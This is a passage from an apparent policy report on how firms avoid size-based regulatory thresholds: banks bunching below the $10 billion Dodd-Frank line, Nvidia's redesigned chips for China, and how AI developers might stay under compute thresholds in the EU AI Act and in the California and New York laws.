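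Both measures add up everything a banking group owns, so a group with $12 billion cannot escape by splitting into two $6 billion banks.

### How economists estimate bunching

To measure bunching, an economist sorts banks into size bands, estimates how many each band would contain without the threshold, and compares those estimates with the actual numbers. The figures in this example are invented.

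| Assets | Banks expected without a threshold | Banks observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| $9–10 billion | 17 | 26 | +9 |
| $10–11 billion | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| $11–12 billion | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| $12–13 billion | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Nine more banks than expected are just below $10 billion, and nine fewer than expected are above it. More than half of the banks that would have had $10–11 billion stayed below the threshold, but only one of the twelve that would have had $11–12 billion did.

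The second column is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, use two methods. The first rescales the distribution of banks from before the rule existed, to account for growth and mergers. The second fits a smooth curve to the bands and uses its values near the threshold, so the estimate depends on the type of curve. Alvero and colleagues assume a power law, in which each doubling of size reduces the number of banks by the same proportion. They got similar results with another common curve, the log-normal.

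Alvero and colleagues found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no important rules began, and none at $10 billion before Dodd-Frank. They checked these cases to rule out the possibility that managers simply like round numbers.

### Who holds back at $10 billion

Morgan and Yang looked only at banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, and counted each bank once per quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five or so years before Dodd-Frank to 77% in the five or so years after it. Before the act, about 15% of banks just under the threshold went on to spend four consecutive quarters above it, compared with 7% after the act. Morgan and Yang wrote that they had seen "no systematic evidence" of avoidance before their own count.

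Hou and Warusawitharana used a wider band. From 2003 to 2006, an average of 10.5 banks had between $8 billion and $10 billion in assets, and 8.8 had between $10 billion and $12 billion. From 2015 to 2017, the averages were 22.6 and 8.1. If the later banks had been split in the same proportion as the earlier ones, about 17 would have been below the threshold. By this rough calculation, the threshold kept about six banks below $10 billion at any one time.

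*Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation* (Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, 2013) is the main dissent. It found no sign that banks avoided the threshold. The study counted how many banks with between $5 billion and $10 billion in assets at the end of one year had more than $10 billion a year later. The count was three out of 36 in 2009 and two out of 37 in 2012. With numbers this small, even strong avoidance would have been almost impossible to detect. The band also included many banks with $6 billion or $7 billion, which had no reason yet to slow their growth, and the data ended in mid-2013, less than two years after the fee cap took effect. Kay and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis once more banks had grown close to the threshold. The later studies, which cover more years and use narrower bands, are better evidence on this point.

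Banks that limit their growth to stay below a threshold seem to change what they do as well as what they report. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged companies higher interest rates. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. But they found that these banks cut back on investments such as bonds and did not change their loan rates.

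This disagreement comes partly from the loans each group studied. Bouwman and colleagues used interest rates on syndicated loans, which several banks make together to large borrowers. Ballew and colleagues used banks' total interest income and the advertised rates on small construction loans. If Ballew and colleagues are right, the threshold cost the banks some profit, since their return on assets fell, but did little harm to their borrowers.

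Banks that wait below the threshold usually do so only temporarily. Ballew and colleagues found that banks' growth sped up again as they crossed it, mostly through acquisitions, and that they bought larger and riskier banks than before. A bank that has to pay the fixed costs of compliance is better off with $14 billion in assets than with $10.1 billion. Reosti (2026) reports in *Ohio bank makes deal to blow past $10 billion-asset mark* that Peoples Bancorp of Ohio, which had been just below the threshold, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Maryland's Capital Bancorp and reach $14 billion.

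Ballew and colleagues report that of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is hard to reconcile with Hou and Warusawitharana's count of about 23 banks between $8 billion and $10 billion in those years, unless most of those banks had only recently reached $8 billion or the two samples differ considerably. The figure of three probably overstates how quickly banks leave this range, but the wave of acquisitions also suggests that they don't stay in it for long.

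### What staying below costs, and what crossing costs

Alvero and colleagues inferred the cost of the rules from the largest bank that still holds back, because for that bank the profit it gives up must equal the cost of regulation. Let g be the natural logarithm of that bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. In their model, the cost of regulation as a share of yearly profit is

τ = 1 − (1 + g)e^(−g)

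They inferred from the size of the bunching between 2010 and 2018 that this bank would have preferred to hold just under $11 billion. That makes g about 0.093 and τ about 0.41%. They estimated a further 0.11% at $50 billion.

By contrast, a simple break-even calculation suggests that hardly any bank should stay below the threshold. A bank that earns 1% on $10 billion makes $100 million a year, and 0.41% of that is $410,000. At the same return, the bank needs only $41 million of extra assets to earn this back, so on these figures a bank that expects to reach $10.05 billion should cross the threshold.

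The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a bank earns on the last assets it adds. The break-even calculation assumes the average return. In the model, a bank has to offer higher interest to attract each additional deposit, so its last loans earn almost nothing. It can therefore stop nearly $1 billion short of its preferred size and lose only 0.41% of its profit.

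The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much a bank earns on its last billion. If the last billion did earn the average return, a bank that stopped at $10 billion instead of $11 billion would give up about 9% of its profit. The same bunching would then imply that regulation costs about 9% of profit, more than 20 times the estimate of 0.41%. Data on bank sizes cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Alvero and colleagues prefer their figure to surveys, which put the cost at 1.8% to 9.9% of profit, because banks may exaggerate when they want lighter rules. That is a reasonable ground for doubting the surveys, but it doesn't support the 0.41% estimate.

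Lost card fees suggest that the cost is higher than 0.41% of profit for many banks. Alvero and colleagues inferred that figure from how banks reacted to everything that begins at $10 billion, so in principle it already includes the lost fees, although ICLE says otherwise. But Kay and colleagues estimated that the fee cap reduced non-interest income by 6% to 10% at banks near the threshold. For that loss to fit within 0.41% of profit, non-interest income could be no more than about 7% of profit, and at an ordinary retail bank it is much more.

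A bank can use its card business to work out what it would lose by crossing the threshold. Hayashi's *Debit Card Interchange Fees Charged to Small Merchants After Regulation II* reports that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, banks exempt from the cap received an average of 62 cents per purchase in 2023. The average purchase was $44, for which the cap allows about 24 cents. Suppose a bank's customers make 20 million such purchases a year. Crossing the threshold would cost the bank 38 cents on each, or $7.6 million a year. At a 1% return, it would need $760 million of extra assets to make up for that, instead of $41 million. A bank that lends mostly to businesses and issues few cards would lose very little. An average cost for all banks doesn't show this difference, and banks with many cards have the most reason to delay crossing the threshold.

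Alvero and colleagues estimated that the cost of crossing the $10 billion threshold fell by about half after Congress relaxed the act in 2018, though they had only a year of data from after the change.

### Who pays when small banks stay small

Banks' bunching at the $10 billion threshold did little harm to the rest of the economy, according to Alvero and colleagues. They estimated that Dodd-Frank's thresholds reduced the output of companies that depend on bank loans by about 0.02%. A much lower threshold seems to have done more harm to the people it affected.

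The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend in all the communities where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods. From 1995, regulators examined banks with less than $250 million in assets about every five years under a simplified test. They examined larger banks every two years, also tested their investments and branches, and required them to disclose where they made their small business loans. A bank lost the lighter treatment only after ending two consecutive years with assets of $250 million or more.

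Cespedes and colleagues found clear bunching below $250 million between 1996 and 2004, but none before the reform. They compared banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 with other banks of similar size. After the reform, the banks close to the threshold grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly, largely by lending less.

Some of this reduction fell on the borrowers the act was meant to help. Banks near the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject loans that counted towards their duties under the act, relative to other loans, and other banks did not make up the difference. In counties where these banks had more branches, small businesses did somewhat worse and independent inventors obtained about 4% fewer patents. These effects on business and patents are less certain than the bunching, because many other things affect a county's economy. But the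 rejected loans are direct evidence that a rule can hurt its intended beneficiaries when firms shrink to avoid it.

In 2005 regulators moved the start of the full examination to about $1 billion and created an intermediate category below it. Cespedes and colleagues found no bunching at the new threshold, possibly because most of the cost is a one-time investment in staff and reporting systems, which banks of that size had already made under the old rules. But the banks that had bunched below $250 million earned more on their loans, which suggests they were avoiding a continuing cost. Cespedes and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right.

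### Several small steps instead of one large one

ICLE expects graduated thresholds to reduce bunching, and the replacement of the $50 billion threshold is the best available test of this. Siedlarek and Wang compared banks before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards, the bunching faded, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

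Banks began to bunch below $100 billion, where they had previously been spread fairly evenly. Many settled around $90 billion, perhaps because a bank cannot fully control its deposits and needs a margin for unexpected changes. Siedlarek and Wang also found bunching below $250 billion, but it was weaker. At $100 billion a bank first faces stress tests and liquidity rules, while at $250 billion most of the rules it already follows become stricter. American regulators have never activated one extra requirement at $250 billion, an additional capital buffer for boom periods.

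These results fit the idea that smaller steps cause less bunching, but they do not prove it. The reform divided up the rules but also removed them for banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, and that relief alone would have ended the bunching at $50 billion. Also, only four banks grew past $100 billion before the change and only five after it, when pandemic relief payments and inflation were enlarging every bank's balance sheet.

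Regulators can also combine different measures of size. A rule on market risk covers any bank whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $1 billion or more than 10% of its total assets, so a bank would have to stay below both thresholds to escape. Hou and Warusawitharana checked the 30 firms under this rule at the end of 2017 and found that every firm above the percentage threshold also exceeded $1 billion. The percentage test had so far added no firms, though it might have discouraged smaller banks from trading heavily.

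### Small banks that issue cards for large companies

Some firms keep the higher card fees without limiting their growth. Chime, a financial technology company, offers accounts and debit cards through an app, but it isn't a bank. The accounts run through two partner banks, The Bancorp Bank and Stride Bank, as Chime explained in a letter to regulators. As long as each partner stays under $10 billion, the cap does not apply to the cards it issues, however many customers Chime has. Chime had 9.5 million active members in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter to Shareholders*.

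The partner bank collects the uncapped fee and shares it with the technology company. Chime earned $1.3 billion from payments in 2024, or 76% of its revenue, and warned investors that it depends in part on its partners keeping their exemption, according to PYMNTS's *Chime Sets Sights on the Affluent Consumer*. If all of that income came from debit purchases at the average uncapped fee of 62 cents, and capping the fee reduced Chime's share proportionally, Chime would lose roughly $800 million a year, much more than lawyers and a second partner bank would cost.

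Other companies use similar arrangements. Glenbrook's *Decoupled Debit* describes a card from Affirm, a company known for instalment loans, that Evolve Bank issues for a fee of about 1.15% plus 15 cents, or 66 cents on a $44 purchase. Cash App also earns income from exempt partner banks. ICLE argues that the Durbin Amendment encouraged such partnerships and that firms designed them largely to avoid the $10 billion threshold.

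This arrangement is regulatory arbitrage in the sense used here, because the cardholder gets much the same service as at a large bank while the shop pays a higher fee. It is less clear whether it defeats the rule's purpose, because Congress apparently exempted small banks to protect their income, and the partner banks do earn income from these cards. The rule counts the assets of a bank's affiliates together with its own, but an independent technology company that contracts with the bank is not an affiliate.

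A bunching estimate, which counts banks by size, includes the two banks below $10 billion but not the millions of customers that another company brought them. The $10 billion threshold may therefore affect who issues debit cards more than how large banks become.

In July 2026, JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, all above the threshold, were reportedly considering buying debit card networks from the payments company Fiserv to get around the cap, according to Pizzolato (2026) in *Can banks skirt the Durbin Amendment by owning a debit network?*. He thought the plan would be harder to carry out than it looked. Two lawsuits before federal appeals courts also challenge how the Federal Reserve set the cap, and the largest banks could lose a large share of their card income as a result, as Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*. A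 lower cap would widen the gap in card income between large and exempt banks, which would increase the reward for staying below $10 billion or issuing cards through a bank that does.

### When bunching is large, and why AI developers are harder to count

Firms bunch most below a threshold when many new duties begin there at once and they lose little by not growing past it. This used to be true of the $50 billion threshold for banks that were only slightly larger, and it is now true of the $100 billion one. Bunching is small when firms have already paid for most of what the rule requires, which may explain the result at $1 billion. It also looks small when firms have a cheaper way to avoid the rule, as the card companies do, so a smooth distribution of firm sizes does not prove that a rule is working.

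How long bunching lasts depends mostly on growth. Banks in Alvero and colleagues' data grew by an average of 7.7% a year. At that rate, a bank with $9 billion would reach $10 billion in less than a year and a half, and would then have to turn away business every year to stay below. Rising prices also push banks towards the $10 billion line, which is not indexed to inflation. In September 2026, Senator Katie Britt was preparing a bill to index such thresholds (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). Indexing would slow the rate at which banks cross the line, but it would also let banks that want to stay below it do so for longer.

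Measuring bunching does not work with only a few dozen AI developers. Siedlarek and Wang did not try to measure it at $700 billion because only six banks were near that threshold. Suppose eight AI models came close to a compute threshold and six were below it. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, six or more would end up below it about one time in seven. A regulator could not accuse anyone of avoidance on that evidence. It also could not compare the models with an older distribution, because developers train each generation with far more computation than the last.

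Developers also control the number a threshold applies to more closely than banks do, so they need a smaller margin below it. They can choose that number again for every model, whereas a growing bank has one balance sheet and must eventually cross the threshold. To find out why a training run stopped where it did, a regulator would need the developer's plans and internal records from before the run began.

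## Can AI developers stay below a compute threshold and keep the capability?

Critics expect AI developers to stay just below compute thresholds while keeping most of the capability, as chipmakers have already done with an American export rule. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, soon released versions that were just under the limits and nearly as useful.

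### Nvidia's chips for China

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits, as the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explains. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures to export the chip legally, and it chose the connection speed.

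The result was the A800, which went on sale in November 2022 with a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2023 Nvidia modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Reuters put that chip's connection speed at about 300 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences. Peak processing performance stayed the same, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). Intel and AMD reportedly pursued similar strategies, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version*.

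CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia's redesign was legal. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, believed the new chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". This is a clear case of avoision, because Nvidia complied with the letter of a rule meant to deny China that capability.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, kept the processing score and added performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its area. Simpson Thacher explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. The rule still depends partly on a label, because it treats chips differently if their maker designs or markets them for data centres. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) tells chip designers that "The rules will catch up." The change took a year, and by then Nvidia had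 shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China, according to SemiAnalysis.

Nvidia next reduced processing power, which the new rule measured. Its H20 chip had about 15% of the H100's processing power but very fast memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that August to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications for it case by case. By then, what Nvidia could sell depended more on the government's licensing decisions than on technical limits.

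An export ban gives a company much more reason to redesign its product than a compute threshold does. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had expected $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter, and without new chips it could have lost most of that. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold can still sell it but has to test it, document it and report incidents.

The best-known example of a capable model trained with little compute also used the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25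 FLOP, more than ten times as much, but the comparison is rough because Epoch inferred that figure from GPT-4o's test scores. A shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's efficiency better than the EU threshold does, because the duties tied to the threshold did not yet apply.

### What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the main run takes

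6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer then spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on further training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. Its legal status therefore depends on whether the law counts the further training.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider generally has to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

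California's rule, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is much shorter. The compute count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same wording.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
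|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training of an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counts | Counts when the developer modifies that model |
| Generating artificial training data that stays private | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly available | Does not count | Not mentioned |
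| Training the larger model used as the teacher in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The words "shall include" do not exclude anything else, so a California regulator could argue that the compute used to generate private training data also counts, though a developer close to 10^26 FLOP would argue that it doesn't.

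The EU's treatment of artificial data lets a developer lower its compute total by publishing the data, without changing the model. Suppose the developer in the example adds no further training, but has used a trillion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of its training data. Writing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all. If the data stay private, the developer's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Publishing the data lowers it to 9 × 10^24, which is under. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell artificial text from the rest of the internet. That is reasonable for data that other people have published, but a developer knows where its own data came from. The main deterrent to publishing is that competitors could use the data too.

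Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations. At 35%, they perform 9.0 × 10^24. A developer unsure of its chips' average performance could therefore honestly report the same month of training as above or below the threshold.

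The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^24 could thus be acceptable for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25. Deliberately choosing the lowest figure in that range would not be an honest best judgement, and would come close to evasion. The provider has to document its assumptions, so an investigator can check them.

A company that does much of its training after release could argue that this compute doesn't count toward the threshold, because the Act's recital refers to work that enhances a model before deployment. The Commission, however, wants providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

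### Fine-tuning and distillation

The Commission's guidelines and the California and New York laws have closed some of the four gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to patch.

Fine-tuning was the simplest of these gaps. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer might have trained a model to just below the threshold, continued training it and called the second stage fine-tuning. The EU, California and New York now count this work from the first operation. The 15% cut-off that Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed instead comes from a scaling rule in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall in error is about the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from random variation, and to achieve it a developer needs

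0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4% more.

Counting every operation does not completely remove the advantage, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, became much better at the subject with less than 10% extra compute. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could spend another 9 × 10^23 on such training and, with all of it counted, finish at 9.9 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos think that fine-tuning rarely adds general ability, so this would be a poor way to imitate a much larger model, but it could still produce a model with dangerous abilities in one area.

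Distillation, in which a teacher model trains a student model, is one of several techniques that reuse earlier models. In kickstarting, a trained system guides a new one, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer starts reinforcement learning from the results of earlier training instead of from scratch. In published experiments, kickstarting needed about a tenth of the usual training steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier system, but only 2 to 5 when it was to surpass it.

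Pistillo and Villalobos base their proposed tenfold allowance for the whole group partly on distilled students about a tenth the size of their teachers, but a smaller student is not always as capable as its teacher. In the one direct comparison they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They also cite a model that used 50 times less compute than its teacher, so no single multiplier would suit every case.

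In results DeepSeek published in January 2025, a distilled model kept most of its teacher's ability, but not all of it. The company used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its reasoning model R1, to fine-tune an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. This student model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, it solved only 47%. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. DeepSeek was not escaping the EU threshold, because both models were well below it.

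Under the EU guidelines, a developer does not have to count the compute that went into the teacher. It must count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but this is usually far less. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10^24 on a student, including the data, the student falls below the threshold. The teacher is above it, so selling the teacher in the EU would bring the full duties. The arrangement helps most when the developer keeps the teacher in-house or when someone else owns the teacher.

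Pistillo and Villalobos propose two changes to the rules. The first would cover any student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. The second would apply the tenfold allowance by lowering the EU threshold for reused models to 10^24 FLOP.

New York's legislature at first adopted something close to the first repair. The original text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined frontier models to include any model distilled from another frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended act, which replaced that text to bring New York closer to California, has no such clause, so it reopened the gap that the original text had closed.

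### Growing a model, or running it for longer

A developer can also save compute through model expansion, adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute with no loss of performance. Most of the models in those experiments were small by current standards, so the saving at 10^25 FLOP is uncertain.

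Current laws count the compute from both stages. The EU guidelines include the training behind any parameters a developer reuses, and the California and New York laws include material modifications to an earlier model. A developer can therefore no longer treat the two stages as separate models, each below the threshold. The developer still benefits from the compute it saves. A model that takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to expand might have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch.

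Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^24. This would treat an efficient training method as a form of avoidance. A better network design or cleaner data can save just as much compute, so it is hard to see why only expansion should have its own threshold.

The remaining technique moves computation from training to use. A model can produce many answers and select the best, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check, using 100,000 to a million times as much computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

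By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user spent a thousand times as much on each answer. An answer that ordinarily cost a tenth of a cent would then cost a dollar. A company serving millions of people could hardly afford that, but it would be affordable for someone who needed one good answer to a dangerous question.

None of the three laws counts the computation used to answer users. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert it into an equivalent amount of training computation and add it to the total. But the amount varies from one request to the next, and the user often chooses it, so a developer cannot know before training how much each request will use. Pistillo and Villalobos also admit that the conversion rate depends on the task, so the same model could be above the threshold for programming and below it for translation.

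The proposed conversions also conflict with California's criteria for its definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when reviewing those definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early and simply if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. A plain total of training operations meets these criteria fairly well, and much better than a total adjusted by disputed multipliers for distillation, expansion and later use would.

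### When a company modifies someone else's model

If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up the compute. If another company modifies it, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. A company that exceeds it takes on a provider's duties, and if the original was in the systemic-risk category, the modified version is presumed to be in it too.

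The two rules leave a gap between them. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model releases it, and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24 of training. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25, so the original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the other company does not become a provider by the numerical test. The original developer's own model remains at 9 × 10^24, so neither company has to notify the Commission.

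The two companies have to be independent to produce this result. The developer cannot just hire the other company, because the Commission treats work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. The Commission also considers who controls the model's parameters, which matters when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service.

Repeated changes raise a similar problem. If the original model's training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit for a modification is 10^25. A company could make three modifications of 9 × 10^24 each, all below the limit, that together amount to 90% of the original training compute. The guidelines include no method for adding up successive modifications. If each one is compared with the model as it stood just before, the limit rises every time. Three modifications, each using exactly one third of the compute spent up to that point, would multiply the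 total by (4/3)^3, or about 2.4.

Three independent companies could also make the changes one after another, without any of them modifying the model very much. Pistillo and Villalobos anticipated this in their 15% rule, which applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". Similar wording in the guidelines would cover a single company that makes several changes, but it would not settle who is responsible when several companies each add a part.

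Because the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could still decide that three modifications had significantly changed the model's capabilities. It may need this flexibility for single modifications too. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's model on perhaps 8 billion tokens, if its examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, while Alibaba had trained the model on about 18 trillion. Even if DeepSeek went through the examples twice, it added less than 0.1% to the training compute, well below one third, and the model became far better at mathematics.

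Companies that modify models can also influence their compute limit. If a company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that can estimate the original at 3 × 10^25 FLOP may use three times as much compute for its modification. Companies therefore have a reason to produce an estimate and to make it high. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit and says the rule is mainly for the future.

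California's law leaves open whose compute counts when one company builds on another's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to train a frontier model. Suppose a company takes a model that another developer trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the company itself has used only a fifth of the threshold amount. It could argue that it is not a frontier developer, and the state could reply that the count includes the original training run.

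### Why the largest developers go past the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 46 times the EU threshold and more than four times the American one. The only other model with an estimate above 10^26 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch calls speculative. The median for the 25 models with numerical estimates is 2.5 × 10^25.

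The scaling rule that Pistillo and Villalobos use helps explain why these developers did not stop at the threshold. If a developer cuts a model's training compute from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24, its prediction error rises by only about 1.6%, which is hardly detectable. If xAI had cut Grok-3's to 10^25, the error would have been about 78% higher. Researchers derived the rule from much smaller models, so the second figure is only a rough guide. But the gap is large enough to show that a compute threshold works like other notches, in that mainly developers that would otherwise finish slightly above it have reason to stay below.

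The developers' spending supports this. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 15 times as much compute for Grok-3 as for Grok-2, when the EU had already adopted its threshold. xAI evidently expected the larger model to be worth far more than the cost of complying with the AI Act.

Larger models are not always worth their cost, however. In July 2025, less than five months after releasing GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers and directed them to the cheaper GPT-4.1. AI developers also have commercial reasons to make small models, which are faster and cost less to run. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10^25 FLOP. The existence of a capable model below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the law influenced its size.

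The American laws in particular give developers little reason to limit a model's capability. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster, and New York amended its law to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million, is unlikely to weaken its model to avoid publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents.

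As computing gets cheaper, more developers will have to choose between complying and staying below the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Smaller companies, for which the fixed cost of compliance is a larger share of the budget, will presumably build many of them. If avoidance becomes common, it will probably start with these companies rather than with frontier developers.

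### Has any developer held back or contested its classification?

Epoch's data record how much compute a model took but not why, so they do not show that any developer chose a model's size for legal reasons. Pistillo and Villalobos do not name a developer that has used their techniques to escape a threshold. This kind of avoidance therefore remains a prediction for AI models, although Nvidia's products and the government's response show that it has happened with chips.

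The distribution of models shows no obvious sign that developers are avoiding the threshold. If they had been staying below it, few models should be just above 10^25 FLOP, but six of the 25 with numerical estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. This test is weak because the list ends at about the time the EU duties began, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

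Outside estimates are also too imprecise to reveal small adjustments. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it. Epoch also has a method for inferring compute from test scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, another Alibaba model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell an efficient model below the threshold from one whose developer has under-reported its compute.

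No provider appears to have publicly contested its classification as posing systemic risk, but this too is limited evidence, because a dispute could take place without the public hearing of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and it can submit its objections with the notification. The Commission has to respect business secrets when it considers those objections.

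The provider carries the burden of proof. To succeed, it normally has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It can use test results or forecasts, but it cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

This procedure should become more useful to developers over time, because the Commission compares a model with the best current models instead of a fixed standard. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. By early 2025, Grok-3 had used about 30 times as much compute as that model. Unless the model was trained unusually efficiently, its developer now has a reasonable case for leaving the category lawfully, with less risk than if it understated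 the model's compute. The developer also has a reason to present the model as less capable than it is.

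## Can an AI product be described so that the law does not apply?

Much of AI law has no compute threshold and applies to ordinary products, such as software that ranks job applicants, if they fit a legal description. The companies that make and use these products also write the manuals, contracts and sales material that describe them. Changing the description alone does little to take a product outside the European Union's definition of an AI system. However, an employer can lawfully avoid New York City's law on hiring tools by giving the software less weight in its decisions.

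### What counts as an AI system in the EU

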